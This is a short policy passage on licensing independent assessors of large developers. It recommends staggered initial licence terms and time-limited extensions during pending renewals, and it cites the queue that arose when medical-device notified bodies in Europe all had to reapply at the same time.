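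In a market with very few assessors, licences should not all expire together. If the first three IVOs receive their licences in the same month, all three will need renewal at once three years later, and a slow agency could leave every large developer without a licensed assessor. Europe's regulators created a similar queue when every notified body for medical devices had to apply again at the same time. The agency can avoid the problem by giving the first licences terms of, say, two, three and four years, and by letting a licence continue while a renewal application submitted on time is pending. That extension should have a limit, or a firm that could not pass a reassessment would benefit from the agency's delay.
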